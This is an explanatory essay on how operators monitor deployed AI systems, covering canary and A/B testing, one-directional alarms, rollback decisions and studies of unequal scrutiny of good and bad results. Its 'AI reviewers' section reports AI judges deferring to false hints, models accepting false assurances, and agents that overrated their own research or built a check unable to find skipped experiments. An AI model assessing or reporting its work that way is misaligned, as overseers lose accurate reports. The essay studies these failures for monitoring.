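# How operators respond when a deployed AI system performs worse or better than expected

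## How deployed AI systems are monitored and what unequal scrutiny means

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how it behaves once people are using it. A team that runs a chatbot, a music recommender or a hospital prediction model tracks figures such as accuracy, speed, error counts and complaints, and compares them with a baseline, the level of performance the team expects. The baseline usually comes from recent history or the previous version. A measured departure from the baseline in either direction is a performance deviation. A deviation that looks bad on the measure used is a shortfall, and one that looks good is an apparent gain, whether or not the system really improved.

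The team can then ignore the number or investigate its cause. It can return to an earlier version of the model, prompt or software, which engineers call a rollback. It can pause use of the system (developers have similar rules for stopping a training run). Or it can escalate the problem to people with more authority inside or outside the organisation.

All of these decisions depend on how carefully the team checks the system's results, and it may not check good and bad results equally. Scrutiny is unequal when a team checks good results more often or more thoroughly than bad ones, or the reverse. Few studies have measured this directly in AI teams, so the evidence comes mostly from the settings of their tools, companies' accounts of their own practices, and experiments on people doing other tasks.

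Monitoring deployed AI systems is a young practice. The most recent official survey is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from NIST, the US standards agency. It draws on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops with more than 250 participants, and sorts monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure holds up, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and large-scale effects on society. Participants wanted but lacked agreed baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. One found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The workshops gathered practitioners' concerns and did not measure how often teams get monitoring wrong.

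### One change, from the test set to live use

Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant on a large language model (LLM), and its engineers want to cut costs by quantising the model, which means storing its numbers at lower precision. The cheaper version should answer almost as well as the old one, but the engineers need a way to check.

Operators begin with an offline evaluation, a test on a fixed set of tasks outside live use. If the new version gets 20 fewer answers right than the old one on the same 1,000 questions, it may not actually be worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that computers round as they add, so (a+b)+c need not equal a+(b+c), and the rounding varies with the hardware, the software and even the batch of requests processed together. The same model can therefore give different answers at temperature zero,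 the setting at which its output should in theory never vary. The paper cites work on reasoning models in which accuracy moved by as much as 9% under changes that should have been harmless.

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon developed a remedy that discards every question on which the two versions agree and counts only the flips, the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. Let *b* be the number that the old version got right and the new one got wrong, and *c* the number that went the other way. If the change did no harm, a flip should be equally likely to go either way, and *b*/(*b*+*c*) should be close to one half. Suppose there were 100 flips, 60 bad and 40 good. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses about 2.8% of the time. That is under the conventional 5% limit, so the engineers conclude that the model got worse. With enough questions, Kübler and colleagues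 could attribute a drop of only 0.3% to real degradation.

Any such limit produces both false alarms, which are flags raised when nothing has changed, and misses, which are real changes that raise no flag. With a fixed amount of data, adjusting the limit to reduce one increases the other.

This test is also one-sided and looks only for degradation. That makes it more sensitive to degradation than a two-sided test, which gives a figure of about 5.7% on the same 60 and 40 and raises no alarm. If the numbers were swapped, so that the quantised model gained 20 questions, the one-sided test would return about 98% and the engineers would move on. Yet the improvement would need explaining, because quantisation reduces precision. Perhaps the quantised model writes shorter answers that are easier for the automatic grader to mark. The test by Kübler and colleagues works for detecting degradation, but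 a team that runs no other test would miss an unexpected improvement like this.

Many teams have less than this. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on LLMs. The practitioners' evaluation methods ranged from systematic tests to "vibe checks", in which somebody tries the product and forms an impression. Often they had results but could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, document retrieval or the model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which drew on a survey of 86 practitioners and 20 case studies, found that 74% of the deployed agents depended mainly on human evaluation. Human judgement may well be the best instrument available for such products, but it lets evaluators choose what to look at twice, so unequal scrutiny could enter without anyone configuring it.

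If the offline results look acceptable, the company sends a small share of live traffic to the new version, which engineers call a canary release. With so few users, the company can detect only large problems. Around 2018, engineers at Uber calculated that they needed about 18,000 users to rule out, with 90% confidence, that a change had made one typical metric more than 3% worse.

Next comes the A/B test, a live experiment that gives randomly chosen users one of two versions and compares the results. The most explicit published rule comes from Spotify. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, sort metrics by the job they do:

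| Type of metric | What the team wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Did it improve? | Minutes of music played go up |
| Guardrail | Did it avoid falling by more than a set margin? | Podcast minutes hold steady |
| Deterioration | Did it get worse? | Share of users with a crash goes up |
| Quality | Is the experiment itself valid? | The two groups are the sizes they should be |

The first three use one-sided tests, and every success or guardrail metric also gets a deterioration test, so Spotify looks for harm even in the metrics it hopes to raise. The quality check has no good or bad direction. If half the users should see each version and the actual split is clearly lopsided, something has broken in the assignment or the logging, and the result is suspect whether or not it is favorable. Spotify's *Beyond Winning*, a 2025 account of its methods, says an experiment must be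 valid to count as informative, and the team ships an improvement or abandons a regression only after that condition is met.

Spotify says it rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrails detect regressions. It warns that products decay when teams declare winners they should have rolled back.

Other operators adjust their response to the severity of the problem. *AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial recommender that AI agents help to improve. A severe deterioration in an A/B test blocks the change, a moderate one sends it to human review, and some metrics are for observation only. A change that causes a moderate deterioration can still go through as an exception if its benefit is large enough. This is sensible when the benefit is real, but if the benefit is a measurement error, the exception lets through a harmful change with no gain to offset the harm. The size of the gain therefore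 deserves at least as much checking as the harm.

Once everyone has the new version, the company relies on live metrics and user feedback to judge its performance. Rao and colleagues report that correct labels for live outputs are often late, expensive or missing. They also quote a participant's warning that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Complaints therefore draw attention to poor results rather than suspiciously good ones. A customer who receives a wrong refund policy may write in, but hardly anyone reports that the assistant's satisfaction score looks implausibly high.

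### Which direction counts as failure

A team can also set its alarms to respond to changes in only one direction. Kayenta is the component of Spinnaker, an open-source release system, that compares a canary with its baseline. It applies a statistical test to each metric and labels it High, Low or Pass. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, Kayenta assigns High or Low only if the 98% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly outside a dead zone around zero, the difference exceeds a ratio the team has chosen, and the metric's "direction" setting allows the label.

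The significance requirement produces ordinary false negatives. In one of Spinnaker's worked examples, a team tolerates a 20% rise in response time. The canary is 23% slower but passes because the readings are too noisy for the difference to be statistically significant.

Kayenta's *Canary Config* defines three values for the direction setting. A metric set to "increase" fails only if the canary is significantly higher than the baseline, which suits error counts and memory use. A metric set to "decrease" fails only if the canary is significantly lower, which suits counts of successes. A metric set to "either" fails in both cases. So when a team sets its error count to "increase", a sharp drop in errors gets the same label as no change.

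Recorded errors can fall sharply because the software has improved or because the error log has stopped working. Many systems write nothing when nothing goes wrong, so Spinnaker advises teams to replace missing error data with zeros. The sample configuration in Spinnaker's *Configure a canary* does this for an error-rate metric that fails only on an increase. Suppose the quantised assistant ships with a broken logger. The old version reports its usual errors, the new one reports none, Kayenta fills the gap with zeros, and the metric passes. If the metric were set to "either", the same fall to zero should make it fail. A separate option makes a metric fail when its data are missing, but according to Spinnaker's table, it has no effect once a team has chosen to fill gaps with zeros.

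None of this shows how many teams set their alarms to respond to changes in only one direction. Armory's vendor guide *Use Automatic Canary Analysis in Spinnaker*, which covers an older version, gives "either" direction as the default, so teams have to choose a one-way alarm. They have a decent reason to do so, because an alarm that stops a release every time errors fall will stop many good releases, and engineers will soon learn to dismiss it. Some experimentation platforms address this with a separate alert for gains that look too good to be true.

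Display choices are a milder case. The experiment tool Statsig colours any increase green by default to mark it as good, according to its *Setting Metric Directionality*, though teams can reverse this for each metric. The colour doesn't stop teams from running tests, but they see the result marked as good before anyone has asked whether the number is right.

A metric can mislead even when it is accurate and moving in the right direction, and changing the alarm settings doesn't help. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, describes a model that predicts which heart-failure patients will return to hospital. The data science team judged it by area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to one who did not. The AUC cleared the usual threshold. The oversight committee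 then asked how often the model was right when it flagged a patient as high-risk, and learned that it was wrong most of the time.

A model can rank patients tolerably well even when most of its flags are wrong. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients will return. The model flags 70 of them and wrongly flags 270 of the other 900, so only 70 of its 340 flags, about one in five, are right. IHI worries that nurses and doctors who get alerts like these will stop reading them. The AUC was correct, but it measures how well the model ranks patients, and the wards needed to know how often its flags were right. The problem came to light only because a committee was willing to question a favourable result. IHI does not say how many other favourable results are questioned in this way.

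### What survives when checks are uneven

A small calculation shows how unequal scrutiny affects a team's record. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes to a system have a measurement fault, such as a broken log, an uneven split of users or a grader that rewards the wrong thing. Fifty of the faults make the change look like a gain, and the other fifty make it look like a drop. The team checks 90% of apparent drops and 30% of apparent gains, and every check finds any fault present.

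The team finds 45 of the 50 faults that make its work look worse than it is, but only 15 of the 50 that make it look better. Of the 40 faults left in its records, 35 are flattering, even though the team has been diligent and nobody has cheated.

If the same team instead checked 60% of all rises and drops, it would do the same number of checks, provided rises and drops are equally common. Twenty faults would survive in each direction, 40 in all, as many as before. In this example, unequal scrutiny therefore lets through the same number of errors, but most of them point upward, whereas the errors that survive equal scrutiny roughly cancel out.

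Measurement errors that go unnoticed also have different consequences depending on their direction. An error that makes a good change look bad may lead the company to drop the change and forget about it. If the error makes a change look better than it is, the company ships the change and the inflated figure becomes the next baseline. If the error later disappears, an accurate measurement will look like a shortfall, the team will investigate, and with luck it will find the original mistake. If the error is permanent, as with a log that never records timeouts, there will be no such drop to prompt an investigation.

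The 90% and 30% rates are made up, and no survey establishes the real ones. Real checks also miss things. If each check finds only half the faults it should, about 28 unflattering and 43 flattering ones survive, so the record is less lopsided but worse overall. The even split between flattering and unflattering faults probably understates the share of flattering ones, because a team that tries ten variants and ships the one with the best score is selecting for flattering errors as well as real quality. Participants in the NIST workshops named a related problem, Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people put pressure on it.

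### The case for acting faster on bad news

There is a respectable argument for treating the two directions differently. Suppose the assistant's complaint rate has jumped and the engineers think there is a probability *p* that the new version is harming customers. If they leave a harmful version running they lose *L*. If they roll back a harmless one they lose *R*: some engineering time and a delayed saving. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *pL*, and rolling back has an expected cost of (1−*p*)*R*. They should roll back when

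*pL* > (1−*p*)*R*, which is the same as *p* > *R*/(*R*+*L*).

If a missed harm and a needless rollback are equally bad, the threshold for rolling back is a 50% probability of harm. If a missed harm is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%. A team in that position should roll back on evidence too weak to support a scientific conclusion, and at the threshold, 19 out of 20 rollbacks will remove a good change. Those needless rollbacks are no sign of panic or bias. Rollback also requires no diagnosis, which matters a good deal to the practitioners van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, who could see that something was wrong but not where.

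The argument supports acting sooner on bad news, but it doesn't justify leaving good news unchecked. The formula takes *p* as given, while a team has to investigate to learn *p*. An apparent improvement can conceal a harm, as when errors seem to fall because the log has stopped recording them, and the loss from that harm is still *L*.

The same reasoning gives a rule for checking gains. Let *q* be the probability that an apparent gain hides a harm, and *C* the cost of a check that would find the harm in time. The check is worth making when *qL* > *C*. If *L* is still 19 times *R* and a check costs a tenth as much as a rollback, checking is worthwhile whenever *q* is above roughly 0.5%. A large *L* therefore justifies checking good results fairly often, as well as rolling back on slight evidence of harm.

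One defense of unequal scrutiny is that attention is limited and shortfalls hide trouble more often than gains do. If that is true, as it may well be, a team should check drops more often than rises. How much more often depends on *q*, which a team can't estimate if it never checks its gains. Investigating even a random one in twenty gains would give it an estimate. Some checks, like Spotify's comparison of group sizes, take so little effort that a team can run them on every experiment and doesn't have to choose between drops and rises.

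### Unfavourable is not the same as unexpected

So far, "bad news" has covered both unfavourable results, which look bad on the measure in use, and unexpected results, which differ from what the team predicted. The two usually coincide because teams ship changes that they expect to help, so a fall in the measure is a surprise and a rise is not. If engineers then investigate the fall and ignore the rise, nobody can tell from that alone whether they dislike bad news or simply follow up surprises, which is a much better habit.

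The engineers predicted that the quantised model would lose a little accuracy, say one point. A one-point loss would be unfavourable but expected, while a two-point gain would be favourable but unexpected. A team that follows up surprises should investigate the gain and accept the loss, while a team that reacts only to bad news would do the reverse.

A health study, unrelated to software, shows why the distinction matters. Renner, in *Biased Reasoning*, followed 590 people in Germany who had their cholesterol measured twice, six months apart. Before each test they predicted the result, and afterwards they rated how accurate they thought it was on a seven-point scale. After the first test, only people who got unexpected bad news were more doubtful, giving an average rating of 5.2, compared with 5.8 to 6.0 for everyone else.

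The second test gave people a clue to reliability, because its result could agree or disagree with the first. People who got bad news, expected or not, trusted a result more when it matched the first than when it contradicted it. So did people who got unexpected good news. People who expected good news and got it rated it as equally accurate whether or not it matched the first result.

Renner's study is far from direct evidence about AI operators. The participants were judging their own blood tests, they rated their belief in a result instead of choosing whether to check it, and only 111 of them received a second result that contradicted the first. Renner also did not assign expectations at random. Still, if engineers behave at all similarly, they are least likely to recheck the results of an ordinary successful launch, in which they predicted an improvement and got one.

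A two-sided alarm, which goes off when results are unusually good or bad, can catch a fault that produces the improvement a team hoped for, but only if the team picks the right baseline. A large improvement will set off the alarm if the baseline is the previous version's performance, but not if the baseline is the team's own forecast and the result matches it. In that case, neither the alarm nor the people reading it will catch the fault.

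## Experiments on whether unexpected results get checked more

Molecular biologists often get unexpected results, so their laboratories are a good place to see which results people question. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on the weekly meetings of three leading laboratories at an American university. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), Fugelsang, Stein, Dunbar and colleagues analysed recordings of twelve meetings, which covered 165 experiments and 417 results. More than half of the results, 223, went against the scientists' predictions.

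When a result matched the prediction, the scientists usually moved on to the next planned experiment, but when it didn't, they looked for an explanation. For 196 of the 223 unexpected results (88%), they blamed a problem with the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature. For the other 27, they looked for a theoretical explanation.

The scientists had reason to blame the method, since they knew from experience that experiments often go wrong for mundane reasons. They also followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 70 of those failed to reappear, which suggests that many had been mistakes. When the other 84 reappeared, the scientists changed their approach and offered a theoretical explanation for 51 of them (61%).

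The remaining 194 results had matched the predictions. A wrong incubation temperature can also produce the predicted result, but Fugelsang and colleagues don't report how many expected results the scientists rechecked, or how many would have failed a second test. The 88% figure therefore describes how scientists explain surprises, and is weaker evidence that they check surprises more. That claim rests on the observation that expected results "typically led to the next step".

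In a second study, Fugelsang and colleagues asked 32 students to judge whether a red pill made patients happier. They gave the students a plausible biological mechanism for some pills and an implausible one for others. At first, the students gave strong evidence less weight if the mechanism was implausible. By the time they had seen 40 patients, that difference was no longer statistically significant. People come to accept unexpected results if they see them often enough, but repetition won't expose a permanent fault such as a broken log.

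Nuzzo (2015), in the *Nature* article *Fooling Ourselves*, cites the laboratory study as evidence of "asymmetric attention", the habit of rigorously checking counter-intuitive results but letting expected ones through. She quotes the social scientist Robert MacCoun on how researchers react when data don't match earlier estimates: "Oh, boy! Did I make a mistake?" MacCoun argues that the data that did match would probably have needed corrections too.

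One of Nuzzo's examples is the statistician Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote a 2008 paper reporting that Democratic candidates could win votes by moving slightly to the right on economic policy. Five years later an undergraduate, Yang Yang Hu, tried to replicate the work and found that Gelman had the sign of one variable wrong. Gelman told Nuzzo that coding errors often give ridiculous results, so the analyst goes back to find the problem, but his results had "seemed perfectly reasonable".

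Gelman may well be right about why he missed the error, but nobody can test whether he would have caught it in 2008 if the result had been ridiculous. To measure asymmetric attention, researchers need the same error to produce an expected result for some people and an unexpected one for others.

### One coding error with two possible results

Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, built such an error into a data test for applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. In 2024 and 2025, 1,036 candidates took the test and let the researchers use their answers.

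The candidates first read about six trials of programmes that matched teaching to pupils' level. All six programmes had raised test scores, by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). The candidates then guessed the effect of another such programme, which Ferman and Finamor had invented. More than 87% of the guesses fell in the same range, so most candidates expected a modest improvement.

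Next the candidates received data from 480 schools in two states and estimated the programme's effect in one state at a time. The files used 99 to mark a missing test score, which the candidates could read in the supplied data dictionary. Anyone who overlooked this would treat each 99 as a real score, distorting the average of whichever group of schools had more missing scores. Ferman and Finamor had arranged the data so that the correct estimate was close to zero in both states, but this mistake gave an effect of about +0.15 in one and −0.16 in the other.

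The experiment randomly assigned candidates to a control group, which saw the state with the expected +0.15 first, or a treated group, which saw the state with the unexpected −0.16 first. Candidates could revise all their answers on the last page. The experiment used the answers from before this revision, and the recruiters used only the revised ones, so the random assignment should not have kept anyone from getting a job.

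The main analysis covers 788 candidates who had shown that they could run a regression, the standard technique for estimating such an effect. At the first question, 7.8% of the control group caught the error, compared with about 8.8% of the treated group, a difference of 1.03 percentage points.

The second question allowed another comparison, because this time the control group saw the unexpected result. About 2% of the control group first caught the error at this point, against 0.5% of the treated group. The difference is a second estimate of the share of people who catch the error only when it surprises them. Ferman and Finamor combined the two estimates and got 1.41 percentage points. Relative to the 7.8% baseline, that is an increase of 18%, which they describe as "almost 20%".

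| Comparison | Extra detection when the result was unexpected | Two-sided p-value | Planned in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 1.03 points | 0.61 | Yes |
| Second question | 1.46 points | 0.06 | No |
| Both combined | 1.41 points | 0.051 | No |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if surprise had no effect. The pre-registered comparison found no statistically significant difference, but its margin of error is almost four points in either direction, so the true effect could be sizeable or zero. The combined estimate narrowly misses significance at the conventional 5% level on a two-sided test, but is significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.028). Ferman and Finamor had said in advance that they would use one-sided tests. However, they hadn't planned to use the second question, and realized it was useful only after running the experiment.

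That matters because the second question carries nearly nine-tenths of the weight in the combined estimate, as inferred from the three figures in the table. If the two groups were about equal in size, the difference on that question is roughly eight people in one group against two in the other.

The second comparison also needs an extra assumption. By then every candidate who had missed the error had two contradictory answers, and some people may have started checking because of the contradiction rather than the surprise. Subtracting the treated group removes this effect only if people are equally likely to notice a contradiction in either order. If they are more likely to notice it when a good result comes before a bad one, the estimate of 1.46 points is too high. Ferman and Finamor discuss this possibility in an appendix.

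Several details do support their reading. The two estimates are close, and adjusting for candidates' backgrounds and skills leaves the combined estimate between 1.24 and 1.50 points. It rises slightly, to 1.54, among candidates whose guesses matched the earlier trials and who therefore had the most reason to be surprised. The effect was larger in 2024 (1.72 points) than in 2025 (0.93), but with samples this small the gap could easily be chance. Overall, this is modest evidence for a small effect.

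The estimated effect of surprise was no smaller for candidates who scored above the median on the opening questions. In the control group, 9.6% of these candidates caught the error, compared with 3.9% of the rest.

More strikingly, most people missed the error whichever way it skewed the results. After both questions, a typical candidate had found that the same programme clearly helped pupils in one state and clearly harmed them in the other, yet about nine in ten had still not noticed the 99s. Some of them may have gone back to look and found nothing, since the experiment recorded only who caught the error.

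### How far a small gap distorts the record

Suppose a team makes 1,000 coding errors, half of which give an expected result and half an unexpected one. At Ferman and Finamor's detection rates, analysts would catch 39 of the first 500 and 46 of the second. Of the 915 errors left, 461, or 50.4%, would give an expected result. By contrast, the invented checking rates of 90% and 30% in the previous section left a record full of flattering errors.

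The record contains many mistakes but is hardly biased, because people catch so few errors of either kind that an 18% relative difference has little effect. A team in this position should first try to catch more errors, and only then consider whether it checks both directions equally.

Published research can be much more lopsided. Nuzzo cites a 2011 analysis of more than 250 psychology papers, in which over one in ten p-values was wrong. Some errors changed whether a finding counted as statistically significant, and more than 90% of those favored the result the researchers expected, turning a non-significant finding into a significant one.

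Unequal checking is unlikely to explain all of that. Suppose such errors start out evenly divided between favourable and unfavourable. Even if researchers caught none of the favourable ones, they would have to catch eight out of nine unfavourable ones for 90% of the remaining errors to be favourable. The World Bank candidates did not come close to that. Other causes probably contribute, such as journals' preference for significant findings or researchers rounding numbers in their own favour.

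### When people want a particular result

The job candidates had no stake in whether the teaching programme worked. This helps to isolate the effect of surprise, but AI operators usually want their launch to succeed. Ferman and Finamor only conjecture that researchers also check favourable results less.

Another limit of their experiment that matters for operators is that the surprise was always a negative effect, so no candidate saw a surprisingly good result. The experiment doesn't show whether some candidates would have become suspicious if the error had produced an improvement of 0.60, several times larger than anything in the earlier trials, or would have been pleased and carried on.

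The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied people who did care about the answer, in an experiment summarised in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. They told participants that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. Ditto and Lopez told some people that green meant they had the deficiency and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. The second group waited longer before accepting the result.

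This is closer to the situation of an engineer watching a launch. But most people who feel well presumably expect a medical test to find nothing, so the bad news was probably unexpected as well as unwelcome, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

Physicists use blind analysis to stop either reaction from affecting their work. As Nuzzo describes it, a computer alters the data, for example by adding a hidden amount to every value. Researchers clean the altered data, deal with outliers and settle their methods before they see the real result. Any adjustment after that would be obvious cheating. The astrophysicist Saul Perlmutter's team used blind analysis in the mid-2000s when it measured how much matter and dark energy the universe contains. A product team could similarly check an A/B test's logs and group sizes before anyone sees which version won.

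Blinding also hides the ridiculous results that, in Gelman's experience, prompt people to look for an error. This drawback may be small, judging by the World Bank test, in which an unexpected result led only one or two more people in a hundred to find the mistake.

### AI reviewers

Language models now do some of this checking, such as reviewing code and grading the work of other AI systems. They often receive a report from another tool first, and the report may be wrong.

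In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether models scrutinize reassuring reports as much as alarming ones. They asked models to look for security flaws in pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, and attached notes from a code-analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others gave a false assurance that the vulnerable function had a safety check or a false alarm that the repaired function lacked one. A careful reader of the code could refute both kinds of false note. The study covered eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits.

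The model deepseek-chat caught 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances about the same operations. On the repaired functions, false alarms raised the share it correctly cleared from 67% with true notes to 79%, because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. On seven further models, false assurances shifted verdicts towards their claim by an average of 16 percentage points more than false alarms did.

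During its audits, Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it only to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. This suggests it could usually detect a false assurance but often didn't try to verify it during an audit. Some of the gap may remain even when a model does try, because confirming that a check is absent can be harder than finding one that exists.

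Changing the prompt did not reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the original functions but by only 7 on new ones, and the smaller gain could have been chance. A separate verification step worked better. The model first tested each claim against the code, then audited the code with a list of the claims that had failed. On unseen functions with false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66%. A second model's 6-point gain was not statistically significant.

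Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found a bias in the other direction. They studied four AI judges that can inspect files or run code to decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. Before some judgements, they inserted a false statement that an expert had already reviewed the work and found that it met, or did not meet, the requirements. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that each kind of false statement overturned.

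| Type of task | Hint of failure | Hint of success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Computer terminal | 28% | 5% |
| Software fixes | 21% | 36% |

Hints of failure did more damage in every set except software fixes. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had correctly moved all 200 customer records but still deferred to the expert and failed the agent.

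The two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of claims. Liu and Gao's false alarms concerned a particular operation, so a model could settle the matter by reading the code. The invented expert said only that some requirement was unmet, and a judge that searches a long record for a shortcoming can usually find something debatable. One failed requirement is also enough to fail a task. Neither team tested this explanation. For now, it would be wrong to assume that AI reviewers are generally too lenient with good news.

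A blanket instruction to distrust earlier verdicts can also prevent useful corrections. When Brown and colleagues gave one to the judge Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of its correct verdicts that the hints overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of its wrong verdicts that the hints led it to correct also fell, from 30% to 12%.

In the few cases available, AI agents that assessed their own research erred towards favourable conclusions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents gave too much weight to a single favourable review from an AI tool, although other tools and the agents' own reviews were much harsher. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a program to confirm that it had run every planned experiment. The program took its list of experiments from the agent's launch script instead of the original plan, so it could not detect any that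 the agent had left out.

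## How people's trust changes after an automated system fails or succeeds

After people find a mistake in an automated system's work, they have to decide how much to rely on the system from then on. Psychologists usually study this by having volunteers watch an automated aid for a while, then rate their trust in it or bet money on its next answers. Neither measure shows whether anyone investigated a result, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about unequal scrutiny. Still, a team that has lost confidence in a system is presumably quicker to check it, pause it or roll it back.

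### Watching a model make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people at a university laboratory to play a business school's admissions officer. The participants had to predict real past students' percentile ranks in their class from test scores, interview ratings and similar data. A statistical model predicted the same ranks from the same data.

The experiment randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out, another saw 15 of the model's forecasts and their results, and a third did both. The control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the actual result.

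The model was more accurate than the people but still not very accurate. In the group that saw both, its average error was 23 percentiles, compared with 27 for the participants. A larger experiment with 1,036 online participants used an easier task, ranking US states by number of departing airline passengers. The model's average error in that experiment was about half that of the participants.

The table gives the number of people who bet on the model, counted from the original data. The admissions counts come from Collins's *An example data analysis*, and the airline counts come from *Reproducing the original findings*.

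| What people saw before choosing | Admissions task | Airline task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Some people in the last group happened to beat the model, so their choice made sense, but most saw the model win. The sample sizes and test statistics in the paper imply that 19 of the 61 people (31%) who saw it win at the admissions task bet on it, compared with 116 of the 181 (64%) who had never seen it perform. In the airline task, the figures were 103 of 230 (45%) and 302 of 528 (57%). A smaller version of the airline experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model win.

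Watching a superior model made people less likely to bet on it, by 33 percentage points in one task and 12 in the airline task. The effect may have been smaller in the airline task because the model's lead was larger there. The two experiments also differed in other ways, such as who took part and how many forecasts the bet covered.

Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but seeing their own larger errors did not consistently lower their confidence in themselves. Some of the lost confidence in the model was a reasonable correction. In the airline experiment, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got about six. People who had seen both the model's results and their own expected about 16. Yet they expected to get fewer than nine exactly right themselves, and most still bet on their own forecasts.

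Participants seem to have judged the model against near-perfection, although their bet depended only on whether it outperformed them. A manager who expected the product to make no errors may make the same mistake, while an engineer who compares a new model with the previous version avoids it.

No group in these experiments saw a model that worked flawlessly. The results therefore show how people respond to watching an imperfect system, but not whether a failure affects them more than a success does.

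### Choosing before seeing any results

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and could then revise their guess. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and the rest read that it came from other people. On average, the algorithm group moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice, and the others moved theirs 30%. The man weighed 164 pounds, so the algorithm group did better.

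Another experiment used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues. Before making or seeing any forecasts, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves.

The most important difference is that nobody in these experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake. The control groups in the original studies hadn't either, and majorities of them, 65% and 54%, also favored the model. The results roughly agree where the two designs overlap. People are fairly willing to use an algorithm until they see it make a mistake.

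Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is confidence in oneself, as the gap between 88% and 66% suggests. Self-confidence can't be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues also had 354 people choose between the model and another participant, and those who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it.

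A third difference is how people learn about a system's record. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed experiments on medical care that other researchers had presented as evidence that patients always prefer a human. When the human and the AI had equal records, patients preferred the human, but when they knew the AI had done better, they preferred the AI. Perhaps a summary of past performance is easier to accept than a series of individual mistakes. If so, an engineer who reads a monthly accuracy figure and a colleague who reads transcripts of failed conversations could form quite different opinions of the same assistant.

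Later work suggests that general claims about algorithm aversion or appreciation are too simple. *In Praise of Computation*, which presented preliminary findings in 2025, reports that people across a range of settings split about equally between a human and an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others kept their original preference.

Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti have since proposed another explanation, which Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* summarises. People may accept a forecaster whose accuracy varies widely because they want the chance of an exceptionally good forecast. This is somewhat at odds with the 2015 data, in which participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get an answer exactly right.

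### Trust after each success and failure

To compare failures with successes, researchers have to measure trust repeatedly. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) showed 150 pictures to 75 young adults and then tested their memory. In each of 40 trials, participants picked which of two pictures they had seen, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

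Wrong recommendations lowered trust by more than right ones raised it. When participants got the answer wrong both before and after the recommendation, bad advice lowered trust in the aid by 4.2 points and good advice raised it by 1.6. When they were right both times, bad advice lowered trust by 3.7 points and good advice raised it by 1.2. Earlier studies had found the same pattern with only one or two failures per person. It also appeared in this study, even though some participants saw the aid fail in 12 of 40 trials.

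Trust can fall more after a failure than it rises after a success even when a person treats both outcomes by the same rule, so this pattern alone does not show that people overreact to failure. Suppose someone's trust stands at 80 out of 100, and each result moves it one-twentieth of the way towards 100 after a success or towards 0 after a failure. A success then adds one point and a failure removes four. If the aid is right 80% of the time, there are four successes for each failure on average, so the gains and losses cancel and trust settles around 80, matching the aid's accuracy. Failures move trust further only because they are rarer and less expected.

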